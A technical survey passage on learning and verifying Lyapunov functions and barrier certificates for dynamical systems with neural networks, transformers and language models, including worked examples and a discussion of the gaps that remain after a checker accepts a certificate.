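Liu and colleagues used the corner formula as a training loss for a drone balancing a pendulum, a system with ten state variables and four inputs. A gradient search moves along the boundary of the safe set to find the states where even the best input fails by the most, and training then corrects B there. They also build B so that training can only shrink the set of states the user allows. After training, an admissible input existed at 99% of the boundary states they tested, compared with 79% for a hand-designed function. They gave up formal proof to handle a system this large, and the filter can fail at the remaining 1% of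 tested states.

Kinks in a ReLU network matter more once the input is free. Zhang and colleagues show this with the diamond B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1 and the system

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u
dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂,

where u can be any real number. Just to the right of the top corner (0, 1), B does not rise if u is at most about −5. Just to the left, u has to be at least about 5. Every state on the edges therefore has a suitable input, but the corner has none, since x₂ increases there at rate 5 whatever u is. A check that leaves out the kinks would accept this B, although the system escapes through the top.

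Zhang and colleagues' condition rules this out by requiring that, at each boundary state, a single input both keeps B from rising and keeps the motion inside the region whose gradient the check used. This is why their method checks combinations of regions. Ren and colleagues' condition is simpler partly because it covers only systems without a free input.

### Linear bounds in place of regions

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), a paper on systems with monotone dynamics, points out that enumeration works only for piecewise linear networks and that SMT solvers scale poorly to deep networks. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) avoids both methods by using bounds similar to those of α,β-CROWN.

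Their condition applies to every state with B ≤ 0, not only to the zero level. With the sign of B used here, some admissible input must give

∇B·(f + gu) ≤ −αB,

where α is a positive constant. Inside the safe set −αB is positive, so B may rise, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. It can shrink towards zero no faster than e^(−αt) and so never crosses it. The checker does not have to locate the zero level, and any sample from the safe set can contribute to the third loss term. Vertovec and colleagues first train the network to tell safe states from unsafe ones, then gradually add that term.

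Like α,β-CROWN, the checker bounds the network's gradient through the chain rule. It also replaces f and g with linear approximations plus a guaranteed error range. Together, these steps give a linear bound on the whole condition over a small piece of the state space.

The pieces are simplices (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in three dimensions) rather than boxes, because the condition depends on several coordinates at once and splitting a box along one coordinate often helps little. If the bounds on a simplex are inconclusive, the checker cuts it at its longest edge. The bounds can also prove that the condition fails, which gives a counterexample for training.

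Each row of the table below is a different system with two to four state variables. Both checkers received the same tanh networks.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Linear bounds | Simplices examined | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
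| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

In the cases where dReal finished, checking with linear bounds was more than 300 times faster, even on a consumer graphics card from 2016. The largest network has 512 hidden neurons, while those in FOSSIL's safety benchmarks have 10 or 15. But checking a network with two layers of 64 neurons took anywhere from under two seconds to 36 minutes, so the system can affect the time far more than the size of the network does. Vertovec and colleagues did not compare their checker with α,β-CROWN.

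### Training on whole sets

All these methods train a candidate first and check it afterwards. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, combine the two steps by computing the loss from guaranteed bounds over entire sets:

L = max(0, ε − low(B, unsafe)) + max(0, high(B, start)) + Σᵢ max(0, high(∇B·f, Zᵢ) + ε)

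Here "low" and "high" are guaranteed lower and upper bounds over the named set, ε is a small positive margin, and the sets Zᵢ together cover the zero level. If L is zero, every term is zero and all three conditions hold at every state they apply to, so training can stop without a separate check. CT-BaB, the Lyapunov method from the previous section, also trains on bounds but relies on a verifier to check the boxes that have not passed.

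Fewer functions can pass when the bounds are looser. In the running example, suppose the method encloses the starting disc in a square of side 1. The largest value of x₁² + x₂² on the square is 0.5, so the second term is zero only if c is at least 0.5, even though B is correct once c reaches 0.25.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues use zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides. A zonotope represents how coordinates vary together and can be passed through a linear layer without approximation error. To cover the zero level of B, the method splits the state space and discards the parts where the bounds on B exclude zero. It repeats this after each training step because training moves the zero level.

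Set-based training produced a certificate in every run on 13 benchmarks with two to nine variables, with ten random starts for each benchmark. On a linear system with eight variables, it took 1.0 second on average. FOSSIL took 48 seconds on the same system and succeeded in eight of ten runs, while PRoTECT, a tool based on sums of squares, took 68 seconds. FOSSIL was faster than set-based training on four of the 13 benchmarks, although the paper calls it consistently slower. On one of those four, which has exponential dynamics, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19 seconds.

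The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each benchmark. A separate test on the exponential system combined three networks with four ways of splitting the space. Eight of the twelve combinations failed in all ten runs, and the best succeeded in nine. On a linear system with four variables, a single linear layer succeeded in every run, while deeper networks succeeded in 30% to 90%. Kranzlmüller and colleagues conclude that the network a problem needs depends more on its dynamics than on its dimension. The nine-variable benchmark supports this, since FOSSIL also solved it in under two seconds and never needed a second round of training.

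### Random systems

If random effects such as gusts of wind act on a system, it is often impossible to prove that the system will never fail. A supermartingale certificate instead gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. It is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 on the unsafe states, and has an expected value after the next step no greater than its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of B at the start. Suppose a counter x starts at 0 and at each step goes up by 1 with probability 1/3 or down by 1 with probability 2/3. Values of 10 or more are unsafe. For B = 2^(x − 10), the expected next value is (1/3)·2B + (2/3)·B/2 = B, so the probability of failure is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Abate describes how the same loop of a neural proposer and an SMT solver can produce such functions. Related certificates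 prove that a random system reaches a goal, or bound the probability that a randomised program halts.

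## Can transformers and language models write down a Lyapunov function?

In the previous two sections, the trained network was usually the certificate itself, so V was a long expression containing the network's weights. Researchers have also trained networks to write V as an ordinary formula, which can be short enough to check by hand and can prove stability on the whole state space. A standard tanh network used as V cannot prove global stability, because its output is bounded and Lyapunov's third condition requires V to grow without limit.

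The transformer of Alfarano and colleagues produced an example for the system

dx₁/dt = 2x₂²
dx₂/dt = −10x₂.

Its answer was V = 10x₁² + 2x₁x₂² + 3x₂⁴ + 6x₂². This equals 9x₁² + (x₁ + x₂²)² + 2x₂⁴ + 6x₂², so it is positive away from the origin, and its Lie derivative, −116x₂⁴ − 120x₂², is never positive. The origin is therefore stable, but not asymptotically stable, since every state with x₂ = 0 is an equilibrium. The hard term to guess is 2x₁x₂². No polynomial that keeps x₁ and x₂ in separate terms is a Lyapunov function for this system. At x₂ = 1, x₁ rises at rate 2, so the x₁ part of such a polynomial rises ever faster as x₁ grows, while the x₂ part changes at a fixed rate and cannot offset this.

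### Building a system around a known answer

A transformer needs many pairs of a system and its Lyapunov function V to learn this task. Starting from random systems yields few pairs, because most random systems are unstable and no general method finds V for the stable ones. Alfarano and colleagues instead pick a random V and build a system for which it is a Lyapunov function, a procedure known as backward generation.

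Take V = x₁² + 2x₂², whose gradient is (2x₁, 4x₂). Motion against the gradient, f = (−2x₁, −4x₂), makes V fall. The vector (4x₂, −2x₁) is perpendicular to the gradient, so motion along it leaves V unchanged, and one can add any multiple of it to f. Adding x₁/2 times this vector gives

dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + 2x₁x₂
dx₂/dt = −4x₂ − x₁²,

and the Lie derivative is 2x₁(−2x₁ + 2x₁x₂) + 4x₂(−4x₂ − x₁²) = −4x₁² − 16x₂².

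This system would be a poor training example because its linear terms are the negative gradient of V. A transformer trained on many such systems could learn to recover V by integrating those terms, which fails on systems not built this way. The full method hides the gradient by multiplying each of its entries by the square of a random function. For example, multiplying the second entry by x₁² changes the second equation to dx₂/dt = −4x₁²x₂ − x₁² and the Lie derivative to −4x₁² − 16x₁²x₂². The Lie derivative is now zero wherever x₁ = 0, so V still proves stability but no longer proves convergence to the origin.

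The perpendicular vectors can also reveal the Lyapunov function. Scaling them to unit length would put the gradient's length in denominators throughout the system. Alfarano and colleagues therefore use vectors like (4x₂, −2x₁), made by swapping two entries of the gradient, changing the sign of one, and setting all other entries to zero. A computer algebra program then expands and simplifies the equations to remove other traces of the construction.

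If V never increases along a system's motion, the motion at each state splits into a part against the gradient of V and a part perpendicular to it. Backward generation can therefore, in principle, produce every system that has a Lyapunov function. But it produces them in different proportions from those found elsewhere, so a transformer may do well on backward-generated systems and badly on others.

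Alfarano and colleagues write each formula as a sequence of symbols with the operator first, so x₁ + 2 becomes "+ x₁ 2". The task then resembles translation, with the system as the input sentence and V as the output. They generated a million polynomial systems with two to five equations, and a million more that contain functions such as cosines and exponentials. For comparison, they also worked forwards, drawing random polynomial systems and keeping those for which a sum-of-squares search found a V. The forward method took about 220 times as much computing per example and was limited to systems with two or three equations.

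### What the 2024 transformer achieved

The polynomial model's first guess was correct for 99% of new systems from the same backward generator. In the remaining results, a system counts as solved if any of 50 guesses passes the check. The same model solved 73% of forward-generated systems, so it had learned more than how to undo the construction. Models trained only on forward-generated systems solved just 10% to 15% of backward-generated ones.

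More varied training data made the transformer much more accurate. When each V appeared with only one system, accuracy on the forward-generated test was 58%. Using each V for up to five systems raised it to 73%, which may be because the repetition helps the transformer recognise the features that determine V. Adding 300 easier forward-generated examples to the million backward ones increased accuracy to 83%.

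In these easier examples, the solution is what Alfarano and colleagues call a "barrier function", a non-negative function that is not identically zero and never increases along the motion. This is weaker than a barrier certificate because it involves no starting states or unsafe states, and weaker than a Lyapunov function because it may be zero away from the origin. For example, x₁² is a barrier function for the system dx₁/dt = −x₁, dx₂/dt = x₂, even though x₂ grows without limit.

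The harder test used random systems with no known Lyapunov function. Alfarano and colleagues removed those that linearisation shows to be unstable, then tested their best models and existing tools on the rest. Their sum-of-squares baseline is a Python program modelled on `findlyap` from SOSTOOLS. Of the three neural tools, LyzNet, which trains neural Lyapunov functions, performed best.

| Random systems | Number | SOS baseline | LyzNet | Transformer |
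|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial, 2–3 equations | 65,215 | 1.1% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| Polynomial, 2–5 equations | 60,412 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| Non-polynomial, 2–3 equations | 19,746 | not applicable | 3.5% | 12.7% |

Nobody knows how many of the systems are stable, so a perfect solver might score 15% or 50%, and these percentages are not accuracies in the usual sense.

The results also depend heavily on the easier examples. A smaller transformer trained only on backward data solved 1.6% of the random polynomial systems with two to five equations. When easier examples made up 0.1% of the training set, this rose to 6.4%. A full-sized transformer trained only on 300,000 easier examples solved 11.7% of the systems with two or three equations, almost the same as the best model. On the set with up to five equations, it solved 8.0%, while the best model solved 10.1%. Backward generation therefore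 seems to help mainly with larger systems, for which forward generation is too slow to supply examples.

The transformer was also fast, taking 13.9 seconds per system on average to produce and check 50 guesses, while the sum-of-squares baseline took 935 seconds. For a rough human comparison, 25 first-year master's students taking a course on the subject each had 30 minutes for three polynomial systems that SOSTOOLS can solve. They solved 7 of the 75 problems, while the best polynomial model solved 84% of the set those problems came from. One of the non-polynomial models, given 100 guesses, also found V = ln(1 + 5x²) + y² for the earlier example that has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

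### How far the checks reach

Alfarano and colleagues had to check whether each answer was a Lyapunov function, because a system has many of them and a correct answer may differ from the one used to build the system. The sum-of-squares checker sometimes times out on correct answers, which can make the scores too low. On functions known to be correct, it timed out in 10.4% of cases after ten minutes, while dReal timed out in 17.4% after ten minutes and 5.9% after an hour. Neither checker rejected any of these functions.

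For non-polynomial systems, the 12.7% may instead be too high, because it comes from a numerical optimiser that searches for violations, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exist. With dReal as the checker, the figure fell to 8.3%. Alfarano and colleagues attribute the gap between their checkers mostly to timeouts. Of the answers for random systems that they used to measure this, dReal accepted 87.3% within ten minutes, timed out on 10.8% and rejected 1.9%. Some of those rejections may be false alarms.

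Even when dReal accepts a formula, it proves the inequalities only in a chosen ball around the origin. A formula such as ln(1 + 5x²) + y² may well satisfy them everywhere, and if so, a short hand calculation proves it. But for most of the non-polynomial answers, the computer checks do not prove that V is a global Lyapunov function, which was the original aim.

### Training on verified answers

Alfarano and colleagues trained the transformer further on verified answers to random systems, which were new examples that neither generator had supplied. This method is called expert iteration. With 1,000 verified answers, the success rate on newly generated random polynomial systems rose from 11.7% to 13.5% for those with two or three equations, and from 9.6% to 11.9% for those with two to five. Accuracy on the forward-generated Lyapunov test stayed at 84%.

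Increasing the number of examples to 5,000 left the scores on random systems unchanged and lowered accuracy on the forward-generated test to 72%. Training a new transformer from scratch on a mixture that included 2,000 verified answers barely improved the scores on random systems. Alfarano and colleagues report only one round of this procedure, so it is unclear whether the improved model could find still harder examples for itself.

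### Backward generation for barrier certificates

*Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (2026) applies backward generation to barrier certificates in the usual sense, with starting and unsafe sets. Ren and Zhao draw a random polynomial B and set f = −∇B + S∇B, where S is a skew-symmetric matrix (its transpose is −S). This makes S∇B perpendicular to ∇B, so the Lie derivative of B is −‖∇B‖². They place the starting states around the minimum of B and the unsafe states around a maximum on the edge of the domain. They turn each example into many more by stretching, reflecting and shifting the coordinates.

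They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, on 100,000 such examples with two to five variables. The model writes one polynomial, and a sum-of-squares program checks it. The table compares the model's success rates with those of FOSSIL and of PENBMI, a solver that searches for B and the multipliers together, which makes the problem non-convex.

| Variables | Language model | PENBMI | FOSSIL |
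|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 54.8% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% |
| All | 61.0% | 36.4% | 58.7% |

FOSSIL did better on the small systems, and the language model did better on the larger ones. On systems with five variables, the language model took 4 seconds on average, compared with 35 for FOSSIL and 55 for PENBMI.

However, the 1,000 test systems came from the same generator as the training data, which favours the language model. Every system also contains the full gradient of B, without the random factors that Alfarano and colleagues use to hide it. The language model can learn this pattern, but the other two tools cannot exploit it. Ren and Zhao also describe a success on a three-variable system from the literature, but one case is weak evidence of how well the model does outside its training distribution.

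### Letting an optimiser choose the numbers

All these models write both the terms of V and their coefficients, although optimisation software is better at choosing exact numbers. SLyM (Fu and colleagues, November 2026) uses the language model only to write the terms and computes the coefficients with a convex program.

The running example, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂², dx₂/dt = −x₂³, shows why fitting the coefficients is easy. If the model proposes the terms x₁² and x₂², then V = c₁x₁² + c₂x₂². At the state (0.5, 1) the Lie derivative is 0.5c₁ − 2c₂, so c₂ must be more than a quarter of c₁. Every sampled state gives a condition that is linear in the coefficients, however complicated the terms are. The program minimises the total violation over up to 2,000 states, with a small margin and with every coefficient between −1 and 1.

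The proposer, Qwen3.5-2B, has two billion parameters and suggests 50 lists of up to ten terms for each system. If none leads to an acceptable V, a local search adds, removes or swaps one term at a time, starting from the most promising lists. Fu and colleagues first trained the model on 30,000 systems with known Lyapunov functions, keeping only the terms of each function. They then trained it further on 820 lists that the local search had found for systems where the model had failed. All the training took 7.4 hours on one consumer graphics card.

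The tests of SLyM used 600 synthetic systems, generated with the 2024 recipe, and 109 systems from the control literature. Each method had 300 seconds per system, and all candidate Lyapunov functions went through the same checks.

| Method | Synthetic polynomial (400) | Synthetic non-polynomial (200) | Literature (109) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLyM | 218 | 108 | 92 |
| SOSTOOLS | 174 | not applicable | 68 |
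| SOS baseline from 2024 | 92 | not applicable | 51 |
| Transformer from 2024 | 81 | 60 | 41 |
| The same transformer, coefficients refitted | 176 | 87 | 59 |
| FOSSIL | 23 | 49 | 50 |

SLyM had the most systems accepted in every column, with 326 of the 600 synthetic systems in total. Its first list of terms was enough for 170 of those, and the local search accounted for 21.

Some of SLyM's formulas are much simpler than the published ones. For dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + x₁³/3 − x₂, a published Lyapunov function has eight terms, up to degree four, while SLyM found x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². Both functions satisfy the inequalities on the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.2. The largest sublevel set of SLyM's function that fits inside the disc covers 58% of it.

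The counts in the table come from a common check that combines interval and SMT methods with dense sampling and a numerical search for violations. Fu and colleagues give a single total for systems accepted by formal and numerical checks, so the number of certificates with a complete formal proof may be lower for every method.

### Why did the ranking change?

In 2024 the transformer solved more than ten times as many random polynomial systems as the sum-of-squares baseline, but in the 2026 comparison SOSTOOLS had 174 polynomial systems accepted and the transformer had 81. The results differ partly because the 2024 baseline was a weak implementation. On the 2026 benchmark, that baseline had little more than half as many systems accepted as SOSTOOLS. It had also run for four hours without an answer on the two-variable system at the start of this section, although that search was no larger than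 the one Parrilo solved in 2000.

But even this weak baseline beat the transformer in 2026, by 92 systems to 81. The time limit is unlikely to explain the gap, because the transformer needed only about 14 seconds for its 50 guesses in 2024 and had 300 seconds here. The sum-of-squares methods also reached their full synthetic total within 3 seconds.

Another difference is that Fu and colleagues ask for a V that is valid on a bounded region, while Alfarano and colleagues wanted one for the whole space. This makes the task easier and probably helps explain why the transformer's success rate on polynomial systems roughly doubled. It should have helped the baseline much less, because the baseline looks for a global certificate either way, but the baseline's success rate rose from about 1% to 23%. Perhaps the 2026 sample contains more globally stable systems, or the baseline program ran with better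 settings, but the published results don't show whether either explanation is right.

The clearest finding is that the 2024 transformer and the language model in SLyM often chose the right terms for V but the wrong coefficients. When Fu and colleagues kept the transformer's terms and refitted the coefficients, its total on polynomial systems rose from 81 to 176, level with SOSTOOLS. After the first stage of training, the SLyM model had 153 of the 600 synthetic systems accepted when it wrote complete formulas, and 297 when it listed only the terms.

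### Searching for a formula one system at a time

A pretrained model applies what it learned from other systems. Several methods instead search for a formula from scratch for each new system, which requires no training data but takes a lot of computation every time.

In *Combining Neural Networks and Symbolic Regression for Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, Feng, Zou and Shi (2024) train a neural Lyapunov function, then replace it with a formula found by symbolic regression, a search for a short expression that reproduces given values. They report valid formulas for six systems, from a two-variable inverted pendulum to a six-variable model of a small power network.

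In *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery* (2025), Zou, Feng and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a transformer to write a Lyapunov function for one system as a formula, instead of using a neural network as the certificate. The transformer proposes a batch of formulas, and an optimiser searches for states that violate Lyapunov's conditions. Training uses a "risk-seeking" rule, which reinforces only the best formulas in the batch instead of improving the average, because one valid formula is enough. A formal verifier checks the final candidate. Zou and colleagues found regional Lyapunov functions for systems with up to ten variables, including some new to the control literature. The method did less well in a later comparison by Cao and colleagues, where it found a verified function for one of seven systems within 40 minutes.

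Both searches can miss a formula that exists. Mitrai and Tang (2026), in *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, search systematically with a mixed-integer solver. They represent V as a tree with an operation, a variable or a constant at each node, and use binary variables to record which symbol goes where. The constraints are Lyapunov's conditions at points along simulated trajectories, with the change in V between neighbouring points used in place of the Lie derivative. Whenever the solver finds a tree that fits the data, the program checks the formula over the whole domain and resumes the search if the check fails.

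Their main example is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 4x₂
dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂³.

The solver proved that no tree with seven or fewer nodes meets the constraints. When allowed up to 15 nodes, it found V = 2x₁² + 8x₂² after 45 seconds. The Lie derivative is −4x₁² − 16x₂⁴ because the x₁x₂ terms cancel, which happens only when the coefficient of x₂² is exactly four times that of x₁². In another run, the solver looked for the formula with the fewest nodes and returned x₁² + 3.97x₂². This formula fits the sampled data, but its Lie derivative contains a 0.06x₁x₂ term and is positive at some states close to the origin.

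Other failures came from having too little data. With only five sample points, one time unit apart, the solver finished in 0.1 seconds but returned an invalid function. With 100 points on the same trajectory, it found a valid one in 206 seconds. Both systems in the paper have only two variables. The number of possible trees grows quickly with their size, so the complete search that the method guarantees is practical only for very short formulas.

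### A general-purpose model with no special training

The language models described so far were small and specially trained. Cao and colleagues tested a much larger general-purpose model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, without training it on Lyapunov functions. Their framework, LLM2Cert, gives the model the equations, the relevant sets and the exact conditions to prove. The model writes a formula with exact fractions as coefficients and, if the system has a free input, a controller. If sampling or an SMT solver finds a state that violates a condition, LLM2Cert returns that state to the model, which can try up to five candidates in total.

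In one problem, the state starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The system is

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁
dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂,

and both inputs must stay between −1 and 1. On its first attempt the model proposed the barrier certificate B = x₁² + x₂² − 1 (in the sign convention used here) with the controller u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²), u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). These inputs never exceed 0.5 in size. SMT solvers proved three of the four conditions. The fourth is the inequality with cos x₁ from the earlier section on SMT solvers, which they could not settle. The model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, showing that B falls at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle B = 0.

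The benchmark has 105 problems about stability, regions of attraction, invariant sets and safety. The model's first candidate led to a complete proof for 63 of them, and the feedback raised the total to 81. Unlike the SLyM totals, these include only problems for which an SMT solver or Lean proved every condition.

| Problems | Number | Proved with first candidate | Proved with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
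| From the literature | 80 | 54 | 66 |
| Harder versions of those | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| New, high-dimensional | 14 | 5 | 8 |

Five earlier tools could together attempt 51 of the problems. By their own, often looser, standards, they solved 19, including two that LLM2Cert could not solve. LLM2Cert solved 40. It also solved 8 of the 10 problems that language models had failed to solve in BarrierBench, a 2025 benchmark for barrier certificates.

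The literature problems may overstate the model's ability, because its training data may have included their published solutions. The success rate was lower on the new problems (57% against 83%), but those also have more variables, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of familiarity. SLyM's results show a similar gap: before any special training, its two-billion-parameter model could already produce suitable terms for 78 of the 109 literature systems, more than SOSTOOLS solved, but for only 126 of the 600 synthetic ones. Verbatim memorization of the published equations is probably not the main reason, since renaming and rescaling the variables barely changed SLyM's score on the literature systems (90 against 91). Published examples may simply be easier, as many have Lyapunov functions of a few standard forms.

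## What can still be wrong after the checker says yes?

When a sound checker accepts V, the inequalities it checked hold over the chosen region for the chosen equations. A real machine may still fail to settle, because the inequalities may leave out some states or be weaker than Lyapunov's, the software may contain an error, or the equations may not match the machine.

### The excluded ball

Chang and colleagues leave a small ball around the equilibrium out of dReal's check. The ball has radius 0.2 in a region of radius 6 for their pendulum, and radius 0.1 in a region of radius only 0.5 for the two-link robot.

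A system can misbehave inside such a ball without affecting the check. Write r² for x² + y² and take

dx/dt = x(0.01 − r²) − y
dy/dt = y(0.01 − r²) + x

with V = r². The terms −y and +x only rotate the state, so they cancel in the Lie derivative, which is 2r²(0.01 − r²). From r = 0.2 outwards this is at most −0.0024. With its default tolerance of 0.001, dReal must therefore accept V on a disc of radius 6 with a ball of radius 0.2 left out. But the derivative is positive for r between 0 and 0.1. The origin is unstable, and a state placed next to it spirals outwards. Every trajectory that doesn't start exactly at the origin ends up circling it at a distance of 0.1 forever.

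Chang and colleagues argue that deviations inside the ball are physically insignificant. That may be a fair engineering judgement for a given robot, but it does not prove stability.

The unproved region can also extend well beyond the excluded ball. Trajectories may leave the ball, and the check guarantees only that V decreases while they are outside it. This confines them to the smallest sublevel set of V that contains the ball. For V = r², that set is the ball itself. For V = x₁² + 100x₂², V reaches 4 on a ball of radius 0.2, and the set V ≤ 4 extends to x₁ = 2, ten times the ball's radius. Li and colleagues avoid this by excluding a sublevel set V < c₁ instead of a ball, though their check still proves only convergence to that set.

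### Claiming convergence to a small set

One repair is to claim only what the check supports. Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, call V and a controller ε-stable on a region if V(0) = 0 and two conditions hold at every state with some coordinate of size ε or more:

- V is positive.
- V falls by more than a fixed amount ζ at each step.

If a trajectory starts in a sublevel set from which no step leaves the region, it must come within ε of the origin after at most V(x₀)/ζ steps, rounded up. Otherwise, V would become negative at a state where it must be positive.

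In discrete time, the next step can jump straight out of the small neighbourhood. Wu and colleagues limit the jump with Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a function can change. Let L_f, L_π and L_V be the constants of the system, the controller and V. If the controller gives exactly the right input at the origin, V can never again exceed c₂ε, where

c₂ = max(L_V, 1) · L_f · max(1, L_π).

For example, if L_V = 2, L_f = 1.5 and L_π = 3, then c₂ = 9, so a check with ε = 0.1 proves that V eventually stays at or below 0.9. The shape of V determines how far from the origin the state can still be.

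Wu and colleagues also prove that the final set can be made as small as desired by choosing a small enough ε, but V must pass the check at that ε. In the example above, V = r² fails the check when the excluded radius is 0.1 or less.

### Covering the ball by linearisation

The linear test from the start of the report would have exposed that example at once, since its eigenvalues at the origin are 0.01 ± i. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, turn the linear test into a proof that covers the ball. They write f(x) = Ax + g(x), where A is the linearisation and g contains the remaining terms. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real part, the equation AᵀP + PA = −I gives a quadratic function xᵀPx with Lie derivative

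−‖x‖² + 2xᵀPg(x).

This is negative away from the origin if 2xᵀPg(x) ≤ s‖x‖² for some s below 1. dReal has trouble with that inequality because both sides are zero at the origin. Liu and colleagues therefore check a stronger one, 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ s, where Dg is the matrix of partial derivatives of g. Since g has no linear part, the left side is zero at the origin, while s can be close to 1, so the stronger inequality can hold there with a wide margin.

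Their example is the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time:

dx₁/dt = −x₂
dx₂/dt = x₁ − (1 − x₁²)x₂

Here g = (0, x₁²x₂) and xᵀPx = 1.5x₁² − x₁x₂ + x₂². The left side of the stronger inequality is √5·|x₁|·√(x₁² + 4x₂²). On the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 0.29 it is at most about 0.97, so dReal could verify the inequality there with s = 0.9999. The ellipse contains a disc of radius 0.4, and every trajectory that starts in the ellipse converges to the origin.

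Two further checks connect the ellipse to the neural function V. The first shows that V decreases at a minimum rate wherever c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂, and the second shows that every state with V ≤ c₁ lies inside the ellipse. If the set V ≤ c₂ also does not touch the edge of the checked region, every trajectory that starts in it converges to the equilibrium itself. The largest region Liu and colleagues certified this way covers 96% of the true region of attraction.

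The repair fails if an eigenvalue of the linearization has zero real part, even when the system is stable. In the running example, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂², dx₂/dt = −x₂³, one eigenvalue is 0, so no suitable P exists. Sums of squares or an exact solver can still check a polynomial V for this system, and neither needs to exclude a ball around the origin.

The guarantee can be lost if a constant in the proof is estimated rather than bounded. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use dReal outside a ball and linearisation inside it, with a formula for the largest ball that the linear argument can cover. The formula needs an upper bound on the curvature of the dynamics, but they use the largest value among densely sampled states, which may be lower than the true maximum. For a controlled Lorenz system, the ball excluded from the dReal check has radius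 0.1 and the formula allows 0.83, so the true maximum would have to be about eight times the sampled one before the guarantee was lost. For a magnetic levitation system, the excluded radius is 0.04 and the formula allows 0.062, so a factor of about 1.5 would be enough. They also sample only inside the excluded ball but apply the bound to the larger ball that the formula allows. Interval arithmetic over the larger ball would fix both problems.

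### Weakened inequalities

Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions for the ducted fan and the two-link robot, which makes dReal accept more candidates. The solver's own tolerance δ, by contrast, can only make it reject more.

Relaxing the Lyapunov decrease condition even slightly can remove the guarantee of stability. For example, if dx/dt = 0.0001x on the interval from −1 to 1 and V = x², the Lie derivative is 0.0002x², so V passes a check that tolerates values up to 0.001. But every trajectory that starts away from the origin moves farther from it.

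A tolerance does much less harm if the condition requires a decrease proportional to V. In a discrete-time example, Li and colleagues require V(next) − V(now) + 0.1·V(now) to be below 10⁻⁶. V then falls by at least a tenth at each step, apart from an error of up to one millionth, so it settles at or below 10⁻⁵. If V is the squared distance, the state ends up within about 0.003 of the equilibrium, provided it never leaves the checked box.

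### Where V decreases is not where the system converges

An earlier section showed a trajectory leaving a box in which V decreases everywhere. That system happened to be globally stable, so the trajectory came back, but others don't. Add a second variable to an earlier example:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁³
dx₂/dt = −x₂

With V = x₁² + x₂², the Lie derivative at (1.1, 1) is about −1.49, so V is falling quickly. But x₁ is above 1, so it grows and blows up in finite time. V falls at first because x₂² shrinks faster than x₁² grows. The largest disc that V certifies has radius 1, so it excludes this state.

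For the levitation system, Hu and colleagues plot the set where V decreases and find it larger than any sublevel set inside the checked domain. They take this as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger than the certified one. The true region may well be larger, but the plot is not evidence for that, as the state (1.1, 1) shows.

### Rounding in semidefinite solvers

The solvers behind sum-of-squares proofs are usually accurate to around 10⁻⁸, but this accuracy is not guaranteed for any particular solution, according to *Synthesizing Invariants for Polynomial Programs by Semidefinite Programming*, a 2023 paper on proving properties of software.

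The running example shows how such an error can matter. For V = x₁² + cx₂², minus the Lie derivative has the Gram matrix

Q = [[2, −1], [−1, 2c]],

which is positive semidefinite exactly when c is at least 0.25. If c is smaller by one billionth, the lower eigenvalue is about −1.6 × 10⁻⁹. A solver with an accuracy of 10⁻⁸ cannot distinguish this from zero and may report a sum of squares, although V increases in a very thin sliver of states.

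Helfried Peyrl and Pablo Parrilo proposed to repair this by rounding the entries of Q to fractions, adjusting them so that zᵀQz equals the polynomial exactly, and testing in exact arithmetic whether the new matrix is positive semidefinite. In the example, the determinant 4c − 1 is exactly −4 × 10⁻⁹, so the test fails. With c = 0.26, the lower eigenvalue is about 0.016, which is too large for an error of 10⁻⁸ to change its sign. The 2023 paper similarly converts a numerical coefficient such as 0.41667 to 5/12 and checks the result symbolically.

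Pierre Roux, Yuen-Lam Voronin and Sriram Sankaranarayanan avoid fractions by checking whether an exact solution must exist close to the numerical one. Suppose that z has m monomials and that zᵀQz matches each coefficient of the polynomial to within ε. Then adding some correction matrix E, with entries of size at most ε, to Q makes the match exact. This lowers the eigenvalues of Q by at most mε, so if they are all at least mε, the polynomial is a sum of squares, and there is no need to compute E. A standard matrix factorisation, with an allowance for rounding errors, can confirm the bound on the eigenvalues.

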